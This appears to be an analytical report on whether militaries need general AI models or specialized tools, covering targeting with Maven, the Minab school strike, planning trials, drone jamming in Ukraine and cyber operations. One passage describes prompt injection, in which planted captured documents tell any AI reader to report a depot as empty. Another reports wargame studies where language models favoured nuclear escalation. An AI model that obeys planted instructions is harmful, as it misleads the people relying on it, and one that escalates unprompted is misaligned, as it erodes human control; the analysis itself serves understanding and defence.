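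*Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting a change in images taken over time from "sensemaking", which means working out what is happening at a site and what may come next. At a construction site, for example, a detector can report that a field has become a building, but the researchers want a model to report that the finished building is probably a data center. They have turned records of such sites into about 2.3 million practice comparisons between pairs of dated images, but the paper presents only the method and dataset, without test results. The case that a general model is necessary is strongest for this kind of judgment, but there is still little public evidence for it.

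### Israel's systems

Israel has used both specialized and general AI on Palestinians. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was training a large language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations between Palestinians. According to The Jerusalem Post, the model learned Palestinian and Lebanese dialects from phone calls and texts, and was meant to become a chatbot that could answer questions about the people under surveillance. The model combines a general ability to answer questions with specialized training data.

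In 2024, +972 and its partner Local Call described an earlier system, Lavender, that did a narrower job. It scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence officers told the two outlets that they often spent only about 20 seconds on each person marked, and that about a tenth of the choices were mistakes, which would mean up to about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike, and neither system required a language model. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, argues in the interview with Manson that AI gave Israel more targets than its military could responsibly process.

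The language model introduces a different kind of error. In *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, a Guardian report published in the Irish Examiner, experts warn that such systems can worsen biases and make mistakes. Those mistakes may also be harder to catch. An analyst can verify a box drawn on a satellite image by looking at the image, but has to go back to the calls to verify a summary of a thousand phone calls. If analysts do that every time, they lose most of the time the summary saved.

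A strike can go wrong even when the AI model works as intended. Cullen (2026), in *Rules of engagement*, thinks this may have happened when the US bombed a school in Iran in February 2026, killing nearly 200 people. Cullen suggests that commanders may have accepted the risk to civilians, but also notes reports that the intelligence databases were out of date. Manson worries that blaming policy lets the people who build and use AI escape responsibility, and Cullen replies that people choose the settings on these systems. A better detector wouldn't correct an old record that labels a school as a military building, but a language model might find that newer documents contradict the record, if it had access to them and somebody asked it to check.

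### Tenfold, then fivefold

The anonymous official estimated a tenfold gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models. Even if these gains multiply, the share of credit each technology deserves depends almost entirely on the method used to divide it.

Suppose a target took 100 minutes before AI. Computer vision cuts that to 10 minutes, and language models then cut it to 2. Computer vision accounts for 90 of the 98 minutes saved, or 92%. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling of speed as equal, its share is log 10 ÷ log 50, or 59%.

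GZERO Media reports the fivefold gain as a rise in the number of targets Maven could process per day, from about 1,000 before it had language models to 5,000 afterward. If computer vision had already raised the figure from 100, language models added 4,000 of the 4,900 extra targets. Their share is now 82%, even though the tenfold and fivefold gains haven't changed. The share also depends on which technology came first, unless it is calculated on a logarithmic scale.

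| Language models' share of the gain | If computer vision comes first | If language models come first |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per target | 8% | 82% |
| Extra targets per day | 82% | 8% |
| Logarithmic scale | 41% | 41% |

An advocate of either technology can therefore claim most of the credit for it by choosing which row and column to cite. The removal test avoids this problem if the official's estimate is right.

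One reason to doubt the claim is that nobody has published how the official arrived at the figures or what counts as processing a target. Another is that some of the gain may come from plain data management. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven at the start, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Software that eliminated all the gathering would make them 33 times as fast without any AI.

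The number of targets also doesn't measure whether they were correct. If a cell of 20 people had to check 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, each person would have about 14 minutes per target. With 5,000 targets, each would have less than three. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to verify targets is already eroding as the process speeds up. Even if the error rate stayed at, say, 5%, the cell would pass on 250 wrong targets a day instead of 50.

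## Does linking many sensors to many weapons need general AI?

Finding a missile launcher does little good unless the report reaches someone with a weapon in range. The US armed forces have often struggled to share such reports because each service bought its own radars, drones and command posts, many of which can't exchange data. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and allied forces. If it succeeds, an Air Force drone could find the launcher and a Navy ship could fire at it minutes later.

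CJADC2 is a concept that guides many separate purchases, so the Pentagon can't buy it as a single system. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found that operations centers still rely mostly on "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read data from several systems and type it into another. Six years after the effort began, the Pentagon had no framework for guiding spending on it or measuring its progress. The services were running their projects largely in isolation and knew little of what the others had learned from experiments.

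Excessive secrecy was another serious obstacle. The officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on the problem, and CJADC2's leaders said it was outside their responsibility. *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025), by the Pentagon's inspector general, describes similarly basic gaps and recommends a policy on how to tag and label data shared with allies. AI coding agents could probably write converters between data formats quickly, but someone with authority still has to decide which ally may see which satellite image.

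### From data feed to strike

Maven Smart System is the closest thing the Pentagon has to a working version of CJADC2. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command was already using it by March 2026, when a Pentagon memo put it at the center of the effort. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since.

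Suppose one of those feeds is video from a drone over a coastal road. Maven's software converts the feed into a common format and puts it on a map that also shows friendly forces. A vision model draws a yellow box around a truck and labels it a launcher, and an analyst accepts the label. An operator then selects the launcher, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other assets that could strike it. The operator compares their distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the drone's camera.

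| Step | What does most of the work | What a language model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds and map | Data plumbing: converters, shared formats, access rules | Code for new converters |
| Detections | Specialized vision models, checked by analysts | Patterns across many detections |
| Ranked strike options | Optimization and fixed rules | Plain-English questions about the options |
| Order | Workflow software and a person's approval | Draft paperwork |
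| Damage check | Sensors, vision models and analysts | Summaries of reports |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. A lot of Maven's speed therefore comes from integration.

The integration is unfinished. At a trial in Nevada in November 2025, participants spent much of their effort making Marine, Army and Air Force data compatible inside Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*. The officer in charge considered it a significant advance that Maven could now receive a standard type of military message.

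### The weapon-target assignment problem

It is fairly easy to rank the options for one launcher. When there are many targets, the best weapon for one of them may be more useful against another. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Each target j has a value Vⱼ, and weapon i has a probability pᵢⱼ of destroying it. If the shots are independent, the value that planners should expect to survive the attack is

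Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

where the product covers only the weapons sent at target j. The best plan is the one that makes this total as small as possible.

Suppose there are two targets, worth 10 and 6. Weapon A destroys the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7. For weapon B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. If each weapon must fire at one target, there are four possible plans.

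| Plan | Value left in greater target | Value left in lesser target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at greater, B at lesser | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 6.8 |
| B at greater, A at lesser | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Both at greater | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Both at lesser | 10 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.44 | 11.44 |

The best plan sends the better weapon, A, at the less valuable target and leaves 5.8 points of target value. The obvious plan, which sends A at the more valuable target, leaves 6.8. A is better than B against both targets, but B is almost useless against the less valuable one. Switching from the obvious plan to the best one therefore leaves 2 more points at the more valuable target but 3 fewer at the other.

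Twenty weapons can be assigned to 20 targets in 20²⁰ ways, or about 10²⁶, which is far too many to check one by one. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, as data fusion is, but in both cases a good answer is usually enough. More than a decade before ChatGPT, Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues used conventional optimization methods to find the best plan for cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets (*Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, 2007). For 200 of each, they came very close to the best plan within a few seconds.

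### Who supplies the numbers?

Once the software has the values and probabilities, it needs no general AI, but its answer is only as good as those numbers. If the staff had valued the lesser target at 4 instead of 6, the best plan would have sent both weapons at the greater one. If weapon A had an infrared seeker, clouds might cut its chance against the lesser target from 0.7 to 0.4. Unless someone updated the table, the software would still recommend the swap, which would then leave 7.6 and be worse than the obvious plan.

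Probabilities come from weapons tests, intelligence about the target's defenses and current conditions such as weather. Specialized models and databases can supply most of this information. Target values are harder to estimate because they depend on what the commander is trying to do and what the enemy will do next. A bridge of little value may become very valuable within a day if enemy reserves are about to cross it. Staff can write a list of priorities by hand, which works well enough until the situation changes faster than they can revise it.

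General models are already used to rank targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Claude, working inside Maven, ranked targets in Iran by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. Without the language model, Central Command could still match weapons to targets, but its staff would have to do more of the ranking themselves. An optimizer that does the matching can't detect whether the targets' values were judged well or poorly. No public test compares Claude's rankings with those of a good staff, so it is unknown how much worse or slower the rankings would be without it.

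### Maven in army exercises

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) claims that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. The study covers how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors developed the software. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The development exercises ranged from basic simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets.

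This was a case study rather than an experiment. Nobody gave the two cells the same task, and the comparison covers the number of staff but not the number of targets each cell handled or mistakes it made. The gain also includes better access to data. Probasco notes that without Maven, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images.

Army leaders hope to eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

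### Machine plans against human plans

The US Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) come closer to a controlled comparison. In each 2025 trial, software teams built tools for one step of battle planning, and military crews worked on the same kind of problem.

The second trial, in the summer of 2025, tested matching weapons to targets. A tool produced 10 options in about 8 seconds, while a human crew produced 3 in 16 minutes, according to a general involved who spoke to The War Zone for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the tool's options wouldn't have worked, and the general gave the example of an infrared weapon proposed for cloudy weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case,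 70% of an algorithm's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%.

Finding the invalid options takes time. Suppose that 7 of the 10 options are valid and an officer needs a minute to check each one. The job then takes just over 10 minutes instead of 16. The software is 120 times as fast as the crew, but the whole step is only about 1.6 times as fast. The commander gets more good options, but there can be too many. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

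In the third trial, in September 2025, human crews and AI tools had to produce complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's plans were 97% valid, compared with 48% for the crews, and the tools took under a minute while the crews took about 19 minutes. Organizers watched for hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, and observed none.

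Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the trials, qualified the results in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The briefing documents also listed each weapon's probability of defeating a given target, which people had supplied. People had therefore done much of the difficult part of the assignment problem before the software began.

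The headline result also compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. It would be fairer to choose the best tool in one round and test it in another, against crews trained for that kind of problem. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning framework, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Ohlund mentioned the particular risk of hallucination in large language models, so some of the tools may have used such models. The Air Force has not named the companies or the technology behind the best result. The trials are therefore decent evidence that software can speed up planning, but not that general models are better at it than specialized ones.

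In May 2026 the Air Force linked several of these tools in a trial called MASH. One set of tools recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons, and a third added support such as refueling or jamming. Ordinary software passed data between different companies' products. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (Henley), a captain who took part said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could finish five or six. Some of the improvement may have come from a week's practice. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026), Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way.

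MASH lends some support to the case for specialized AI, because its designers divided planning into narrow functions that worked together. But people had to define each function in advance, and a chain of narrow tools may have trouble with a problem that fits none of them.

### Counting strikes in Iran

US forces struck at least 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, but the pace then fell. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. If 1,000 of those were struck on the first day, the average for the other 37 days was about 324 a day, less than a third of the opening pace.

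The drop could have several causes. Planners can prepare many first-day targets before a war begins, and the easiest targets disappear early. Aircraft need maintenance, and missile stocks run down. Any of these would make faster targeting software less useful after the first day. Stanley doubted that US supply chains could support such a pace for months or years, and said the Pentagon also needed to connect its logistics data.

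The assignment example also shows why strike counts are a poor measure of advantage. The obvious plan and the best plan both strike two targets, but the obvious plan leaves more of the targets' value intact. Strike counts also include strikes on the wrong building.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, US forces bombed a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed at least 123 children, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus, which cites Bloomberg. The legal journal Just Security reports that, according to the military's preliminary finding, outdated coding in the Defense Intelligence Agency's records caused a targeting error.

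US media published more of the Pentagon investigators' findings in September, and China's state broadcaster CCTV summarized them. Analysts had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

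By contrast, three sources had earlier told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Either staff relied on a warning that never came, officials ignored warnings they received, or both happened at different stages. The Pentagon could clear this up by publishing its findings, which lawmakers demanded in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

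If the September account is right, a better connection between the two databases might have prevented the strike without any AI. A simple rule could have compared the databases by location and blocked any target with conflicting records until a person resolved the conflict. A language model would have needed the same connection to read the 2019 note. If CNN's sources are right, neither the rule nor a language model would have been enough, because officials were free to ignore the alert.

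Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The case also shows that faster weapon matching can be dangerous, because an optimizer will select a suitable weapon for a school that has been mislabeled as a naval building.

### Language models as planners

The case for needing general models is strongest in deciding what a campaign should achieve and predicting how the enemy will respond. No table of probabilities covers every possible enemy reaction, and a planner has to combine politics, geography, logistics and guesses about people. Researchers have tested language models on these decisions mainly through written scenarios and wargames.

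The 2025 *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, by Jensen and colleagues at CSIS, tested seven models on 400 expert-written foreign policy scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to recommend less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A headquarters that switched language models could therefore unintentionally change the advice it received, which is relevant now that the Pentagon has replaced Claude.

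Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer simulations for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give in or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive under a deadline.

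These results are a good reason not to let a language model control escalation, but they are weaker evidence about how an army's planning tool would behave. The models played one another, with no human players for comparison, and may have treated the crisis as a game to win. Newer models may also act differently. The effect of the deadline is still worrying, because commanders want these tools most when time is short.

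The US Air Force wants to use general models as players in its wargames. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" and play against one another, against people or alongside them, according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026). Conventional simulations can calculate fuel use and missile hits, but they can't easily represent a commander who panics or tries something unusual. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, suggested that simulated personalities for commanders might help represent the fog of war, which current games handle badly.

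The Air Force will have trouble checking whether those personalities are realistic. China hasn't fought a major war recently, so there is little behavior to compare a simulated Chinese commander with. An unrealistic opponent could teach officers to expect the wrong moves. But a language model can be less accurate in a wargame than in a strike, because players can discuss a strange move and reject it before anyone fires a weapon.

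## Do enemy countermeasures favor general AI?

In war, the enemy studies the weapons it faces and changes its frequencies, decoys and tactics. Developers tune a specialized system to the enemy they have already seen, so each change makes it less useful. The side that adapts fastest may therefore gain a lasting advantage, and that could favor general AI, which can work on problems that nobody trained it for. The Australian Army Research Centre calls the ability to rapidly adapt and counter drones a core determinant of effectiveness in battle. It is less clear whether general AI is the best way to adapt quickly. Ukraine offers the most evidence, because the two sides have been countering each other's weapons there for almost five years.

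### How enemies defeat trained models

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, as when snow in Ukraine caused Maven's detectors to make errors. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a shift caused by a Russian retreat. In 2022, a team of Ukrainian volunteers, later called Avengers, trained models on roadside camera video to track Russian columns. After the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, few of their vehicles drove past such cameras. The team switched to drone video, in which vehicles appeared at different angles, sizes and resolutions.

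Decoys cause a different problem. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and a detector that labels an inflatable tank as a tank is doing roughly what its developers trained it to do. Suppose an enemy sets out three decoys for every real launcher. If the detector can't tell them apart, only 25% of its detections are launchers. Adding a thermal camera that rejects 80% of the decoys and keeps 95% of the launchers would raise the share to 61%, though the enemy could reduce that gain by putting heaters in the decoys.

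An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A simple detector might multiply each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight, add up the results and report a tank if the total is above zero. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total will reduce it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a person would barely notice the change, but it could be enough to make the detector miss a tank.

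Real neural networks are more complicated but have a similar weakness. This weakness is harder to exploit on a battlefield, because a pattern painted on a vehicle has to work from many angles and distances and in different light. The attacker also usually needs a copy of the model or a similar one to design the pattern. The attacker could get the model from a captured drone, but Ukrainian companies encrypt their drones' software, which makes it harder to extract.

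### Jamming satellite guidance

Jamming has been the most damaging countermeasure in Ukraine, and it works even on weapons without AI. Signals from navigation satellites are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter on the battlefield can easily overpower them.

The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by GPS. DOT&E's *Excalibur*, from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported accuracy better than 10 meters and 87% reliability for the 87 shells that US units had fired in Iraq by October 2010. In Ukraine, the shell's hit rate fell below 10% within months, and Ukraine's military stopped using it, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments described in a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal reprinted. Reliability and hit rate are different measures, but the drop in performance was clearly very large.

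Guided bombs have the same weakness. According to *Jamming JDAM*, from the London defense research institute RUSI, an American JDAM guidance kit can bring a bomb within 5 meters of its target with GPS. If jamming blocks GPS, the kit relies on motion sensors and can bring the bomb within only 30 meters. If these distances are circular error probables, meaning that half of the bombs land within them, an air force needs 1 bomb with GPS and 30 without it for a 90% chance of landing at least one within 10 meters of the target.

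Russia has regained some of the accuracy that its bombs lost to jamming. The Ukrainian outlet Texty counted craters in satellite images, and Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) summarizes the results. In an area near Pokrovsk in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters were outside open fields, 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected if the bombs had fallen at random. Near Huliaipole in May to July 2026, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5. Texty didn't know where the Russians were aiming, and it compared two different parts of the front, so the ratio is only a rough sign of accuracy.

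The researchers credit better antennas. Russia's Kometa antenna has several receiving elements, and a processor combines their signals so that those arriving from a jammer's direction cancel out. In principle, an antenna with n elements can cancel the signals of n − 1 jammers in different directions. The antennas on Russian bombs had gone from four elements to eight by March 2024 and to 12 by April 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence reports that a 16-element version is in mass production. A coding agent might have improved the processor's software in a day, but Russia still had to manufacture the antennas.

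Accuracy near Huliaipole slipped slightly between May and July, which the researchers think may mean that Ukrainian jamming was catching up.

### Guidance modules and fiber-optic cable

Soldiers use portable jammers, which cover a radius of 200 to 300 meters, to protect valuable equipment from small attack drones. A guidance module lets the drone's pilot lock onto the target from outside that radius. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells such a module for $50 to $100. It uses one algorithm to follow the target, another to fly the drone, and a neural network to keep refining the target's outline.

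CSIS reports, based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and the companies that make such systems, that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. It counts a drone as successful if it comes down within a "reasonable radius". RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* cites a higher baseline from a veteran's article in War on the Rocks, which says that 43% of missions with ordinary drones hit their target and about 31% failed because of jamming. If the jammed drones had done as well as the rest, 62% would have hit. Depending on which baseline is right, autonomous navigation multiplies hits by 1.6 to 8.

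Even the low end of that range is a large gain for a $100 part with no general model. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the total. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

Another way to avoid jamming is to control a drone through a fiber-optic cable that it unspools as it flies, which leaves no radio link to jam. The Atlantic Council puts the range of these drones at more than 30 kilometers, and thinks they helped make Ukraine's position in the Russian region of Kursk unsustainable before its withdrawal in March 2025. Their use has been limited by the supply of cable, most of which both sides import from China. A 50-kilometer spool used to cost about $300 and now costs about $2,500, the Kyiv Independent reports, while an entire radio-controlled drone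 can cost as little as $350.

### How much is a faster update worth?

Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at CNA, found that Russia and Ukraine were developing new drones and new defenses against them every two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

Suppose enemy countermeasures halve a weapon's effectiveness every 30 days, and each update restores it completely. If updates arrive every T days, average effectiveness is

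A = (1 − 0.5^(T/30)) / (0.693 × T/30)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Days between updates | Average effectiveness |
|---|---|
| 90 | 42% |
| 30 | 72% |
| 14 | 85% |
| 7 | 92% |
| 1 | 99% |

Updating every 14 days instead of every 90 doubles average effectiveness, and updating daily adds another 16%. Most of the gain therefore comes from reaching a two-week cycle, which Ukraine and Russia have sometimes managed with human engineers.

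If enemy countermeasures halve effectiveness every 3 days instead of every 30, a force that updates every two weeks averages only 30% effectiveness and has to update every 1.4 days to get back to 85%. An enemy might reach that pace by using general AI to search for countermeasures, and human engineers alone would then struggle to keep up. But if both sides become ten times faster, average effectiveness stays the same.

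The model also assumes that each update is fully current when it arrives. In practice, engineers work from older data. Ukraine's Zvook system, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week of recordings before its developers can train it to recognize a new type. They then update every station remotely. With a one-week delay between data and update, a weapon updated every 14 days averages 73% instead of 85%. Shortening the delay to one day would raise the average to 83%.

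Real systems can also lose effectiveness much more suddenly. RUSI reports that in one operation near Pokrovsk, Russia brought in hundreds of drone operators whose drones used a frequency that Ukrainian defenses weren't prepared for. Several villages fell before the Ukrainians adapted. A defense that recovered in two days instead of two weeks might have saved some of them.

### Electronic warfare systems that learn

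A specialized system can also learn during a battle. A traditional radar jammer compares each signal it receives with a library of known radars and uses the response stored for the closest match. If a radar isn't in the library, engineers have to record its signal, work out a response and distribute an update.

A learning jammer measures the features of an unfamiliar radar signal, such as its frequency and the length and spacing of its pulses. It then tries its jamming techniques one after another, monitors how the radar reacts and favors those that seem to work. With eight techniques, each tried five times at one try a second, it would have a rough ranking after 40 seconds. It doesn't need to be able to write code or plan a campaign. In 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT's release, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a program to build such jammers.

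A jammer that learns from feedback has no access to the enemy's radar screen, so it has to measure its success from the signals the radar sends out. An enemy that knows this can pretend to be jammed and so train the system to prefer a technique that doesn't work.

Much of the adaptation in Ukraine is simpler still. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian firmware for drone radios that diagnoses jamming as it happens and automatically switches channels. The firmware changes frequencies in a predictable pattern, so an enemy could in theory imitate the pilot's signal, but Russian units seem much better at jamming signals than at faking them.

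All these systems choose from options that their designers gave them. A radio that can switch among 20 channels will quickly find the five that the enemy hasn't jammed, but if the enemy jams all 20, somebody outside the weapon has to come up with an alternative, such as a fiber-optic cable.

### In the weapon or in the workshop?

Ukraine's experience gives little reason to put a general model in the weapon itself. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that models trained for specific, predictable tasks are easier to put on drones, because they don't need much processing power, memory or access to a data cloud. A drone could use a frontier model in a distant data center, but it would need a radio link, and guidance modules are valuable largely because they work without one. Small general models may eventually run on cheap drone computers,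 but they would still have to follow targets such as trucks better than a $100 module does.

Avengers also found that several small models, each trained on one kind of footage, were much more accurate than one comprehensive model. That comparison predates today's frontier models, so it is better evidence of what Ukraine could field during the war than of what will always work best.

General AI is more likely to be useful in the workshop behind the front. A coding agent could examine recordings of a new Russian signal, write software to recognize it and test the software on old recordings. It could then prepare the update for an engineer to approve, but the weapon that received the update would still be specialized.

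How much time this saves depends on how the engineers were spending their time. Suppose a 14-day update consists of seven days collecting data, five days labeling, programming and training, and two days of field tests. If agents cut the five days to half a day but did not shorten the data collection or field tests, the cycle would take nine and a half days, and average effectiveness would rise from 85% to 90%. Hardware can take even longer to update. Skydio, an American drone maker, sent Ukraine a drone that used fixed radio frequencies because the company had followed US military requirements from the early 2010s. Russian jamming defeated the drone, and Skydio made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while it developed a replacement.

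Coding agents may also be more valuable to other countries than Ukraine's experience suggests. Phachulia (2026), in *Innovation Under Fire*, describes development cycles there shrinking from years to weeks or even days, but that happened during a full-scale war, with many skilled engineers close to the front. A country with few such engineers might gain much more from agents that can do part of their work.

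Software is only part of adaptation. Rubicon, a Russian unit that develops new drone tactics, hunts Ukrainian drone crews, radars and jamming equipment. According to a report cited by RUSI, Rubicon destroyed 70% of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. A better target detector doesn't solve that problem, but a general model might help staff notice the pattern of attacks early and might suggest ways to hide the crews.

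Enemies also copy good ideas. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that Russia copied Ukrainian drone tactics and so reduced Ukraine's advantage from them. CSIS found that an enemy can copy drone hardware in weeks, but that encryption slows the copying of software considerably. Faster adaptation gives a force a series of temporary leads, which become a lasting advantage only if the force can keep producing new ones or use one to win a campaign.

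On this evidence, an army would lose very little today by removing general models from its drones and jammers, but it could lose much more by removing them from its workshops, especially if its enemy kept using them.

### Deceiving general models

Enemies can deceive general models too, sometimes in ways that wouldn't affect a specialized one. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the company's image model CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. CLIP had learned to read from captioned pictures, so the label misled it. A detector trained only to recognize fruit by its shape and color would probably have ignored the writing.

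Language models are vulnerable to a related attack called prompt injection. A model receives both its instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. An enemy could plant papers for the other side to capture, with a line telling any AI that reads them to report a certain depot as empty. An enemy that can buy access to a commercial frontier model could also test thousands of false messages on it, and some that work may also fool the version in a military headquarters. It would be harder for the enemy to test attacks on a small, encrypted detector.

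General models have an advantage against decoys because they can consider more than an object's appearance. A company of tanks that leaves no tracks, receives no fuel and sends no radio messages is suspicious. But an enemy that anticipates this check can fake the radio messages too, and the RAND team expects AI to make this kind of deception easier.

Deception also limits how quickly a force can safely update its weapons. If Zvook's developers trained it on recordings that Russia had faked, the remote update would carry the error to every station at once. Engineers can screen new data and test each update before release, but the old software stays in use while they do so.

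## Have general models overtaken specialized tools in cyber operations?

In cyber operations the weapon is software, so a general model can help build it and then carry out the attack. A coding agent can also help engineers update a drone's software, but the drone still has to reach its target. The strongest evidence that general models can carry out cyberattacks comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a well-secured simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help.

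Attackers look for a flaw in a program or its configuration. They test whether the flaw is real, use it to get into a network, and then work toward the data or machine they want. Defenders look for the same flaws, fix them, and watch for intruders, so finding and testing flaws is much the same work for both sides.

### Fuzzers and anomaly detectors

The standard specialized tool for finding flaws is a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Fuzzers are cheap and can run for weeks, and each crash they record is solid evidence of a fault.

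Fuzzers have trouble when a program accepts only very particular inputs. Suppose a program opens a file only if its first four bytes match a certain code. A random file matches about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a fuzzer running 1,000 random tests a second would need about 50 days on average. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build on it. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, they need only about 1,000 tries, or one second. But if it checks all four at once, a nearly correct file gets no further than a random one. A language model can read the code, work out what the program requires and write a valid file.

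In cyber defense, anomaly detectors learn a network's normal activity and alert staff to anything unusual. They work well when a machine suddenly sends out a huge amount of data at night, but less well when an intruder with a stolen password behaves like an employee. Most of their alerts can also be false because intrusions, like missile launchers in satellite images, are rare.

### DARPA's mixed systems

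DARPA has run two contests for fully automatic cyber systems, one before large language models and one after. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, the systems attacked and defended programs written for the contest. In the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, they used language models to help find and repair flaws in real open-source software.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code and results of the seven finalists. In the final, each system had about 143 hours to examine 53 software projects, with $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organizers wrote most of the flaws so that the models could not have seen them in training. Teams earned up to 2 points for proving a flaw with an input that triggered it, and up to 6 for a repair that removed the flaw and kept the software working.

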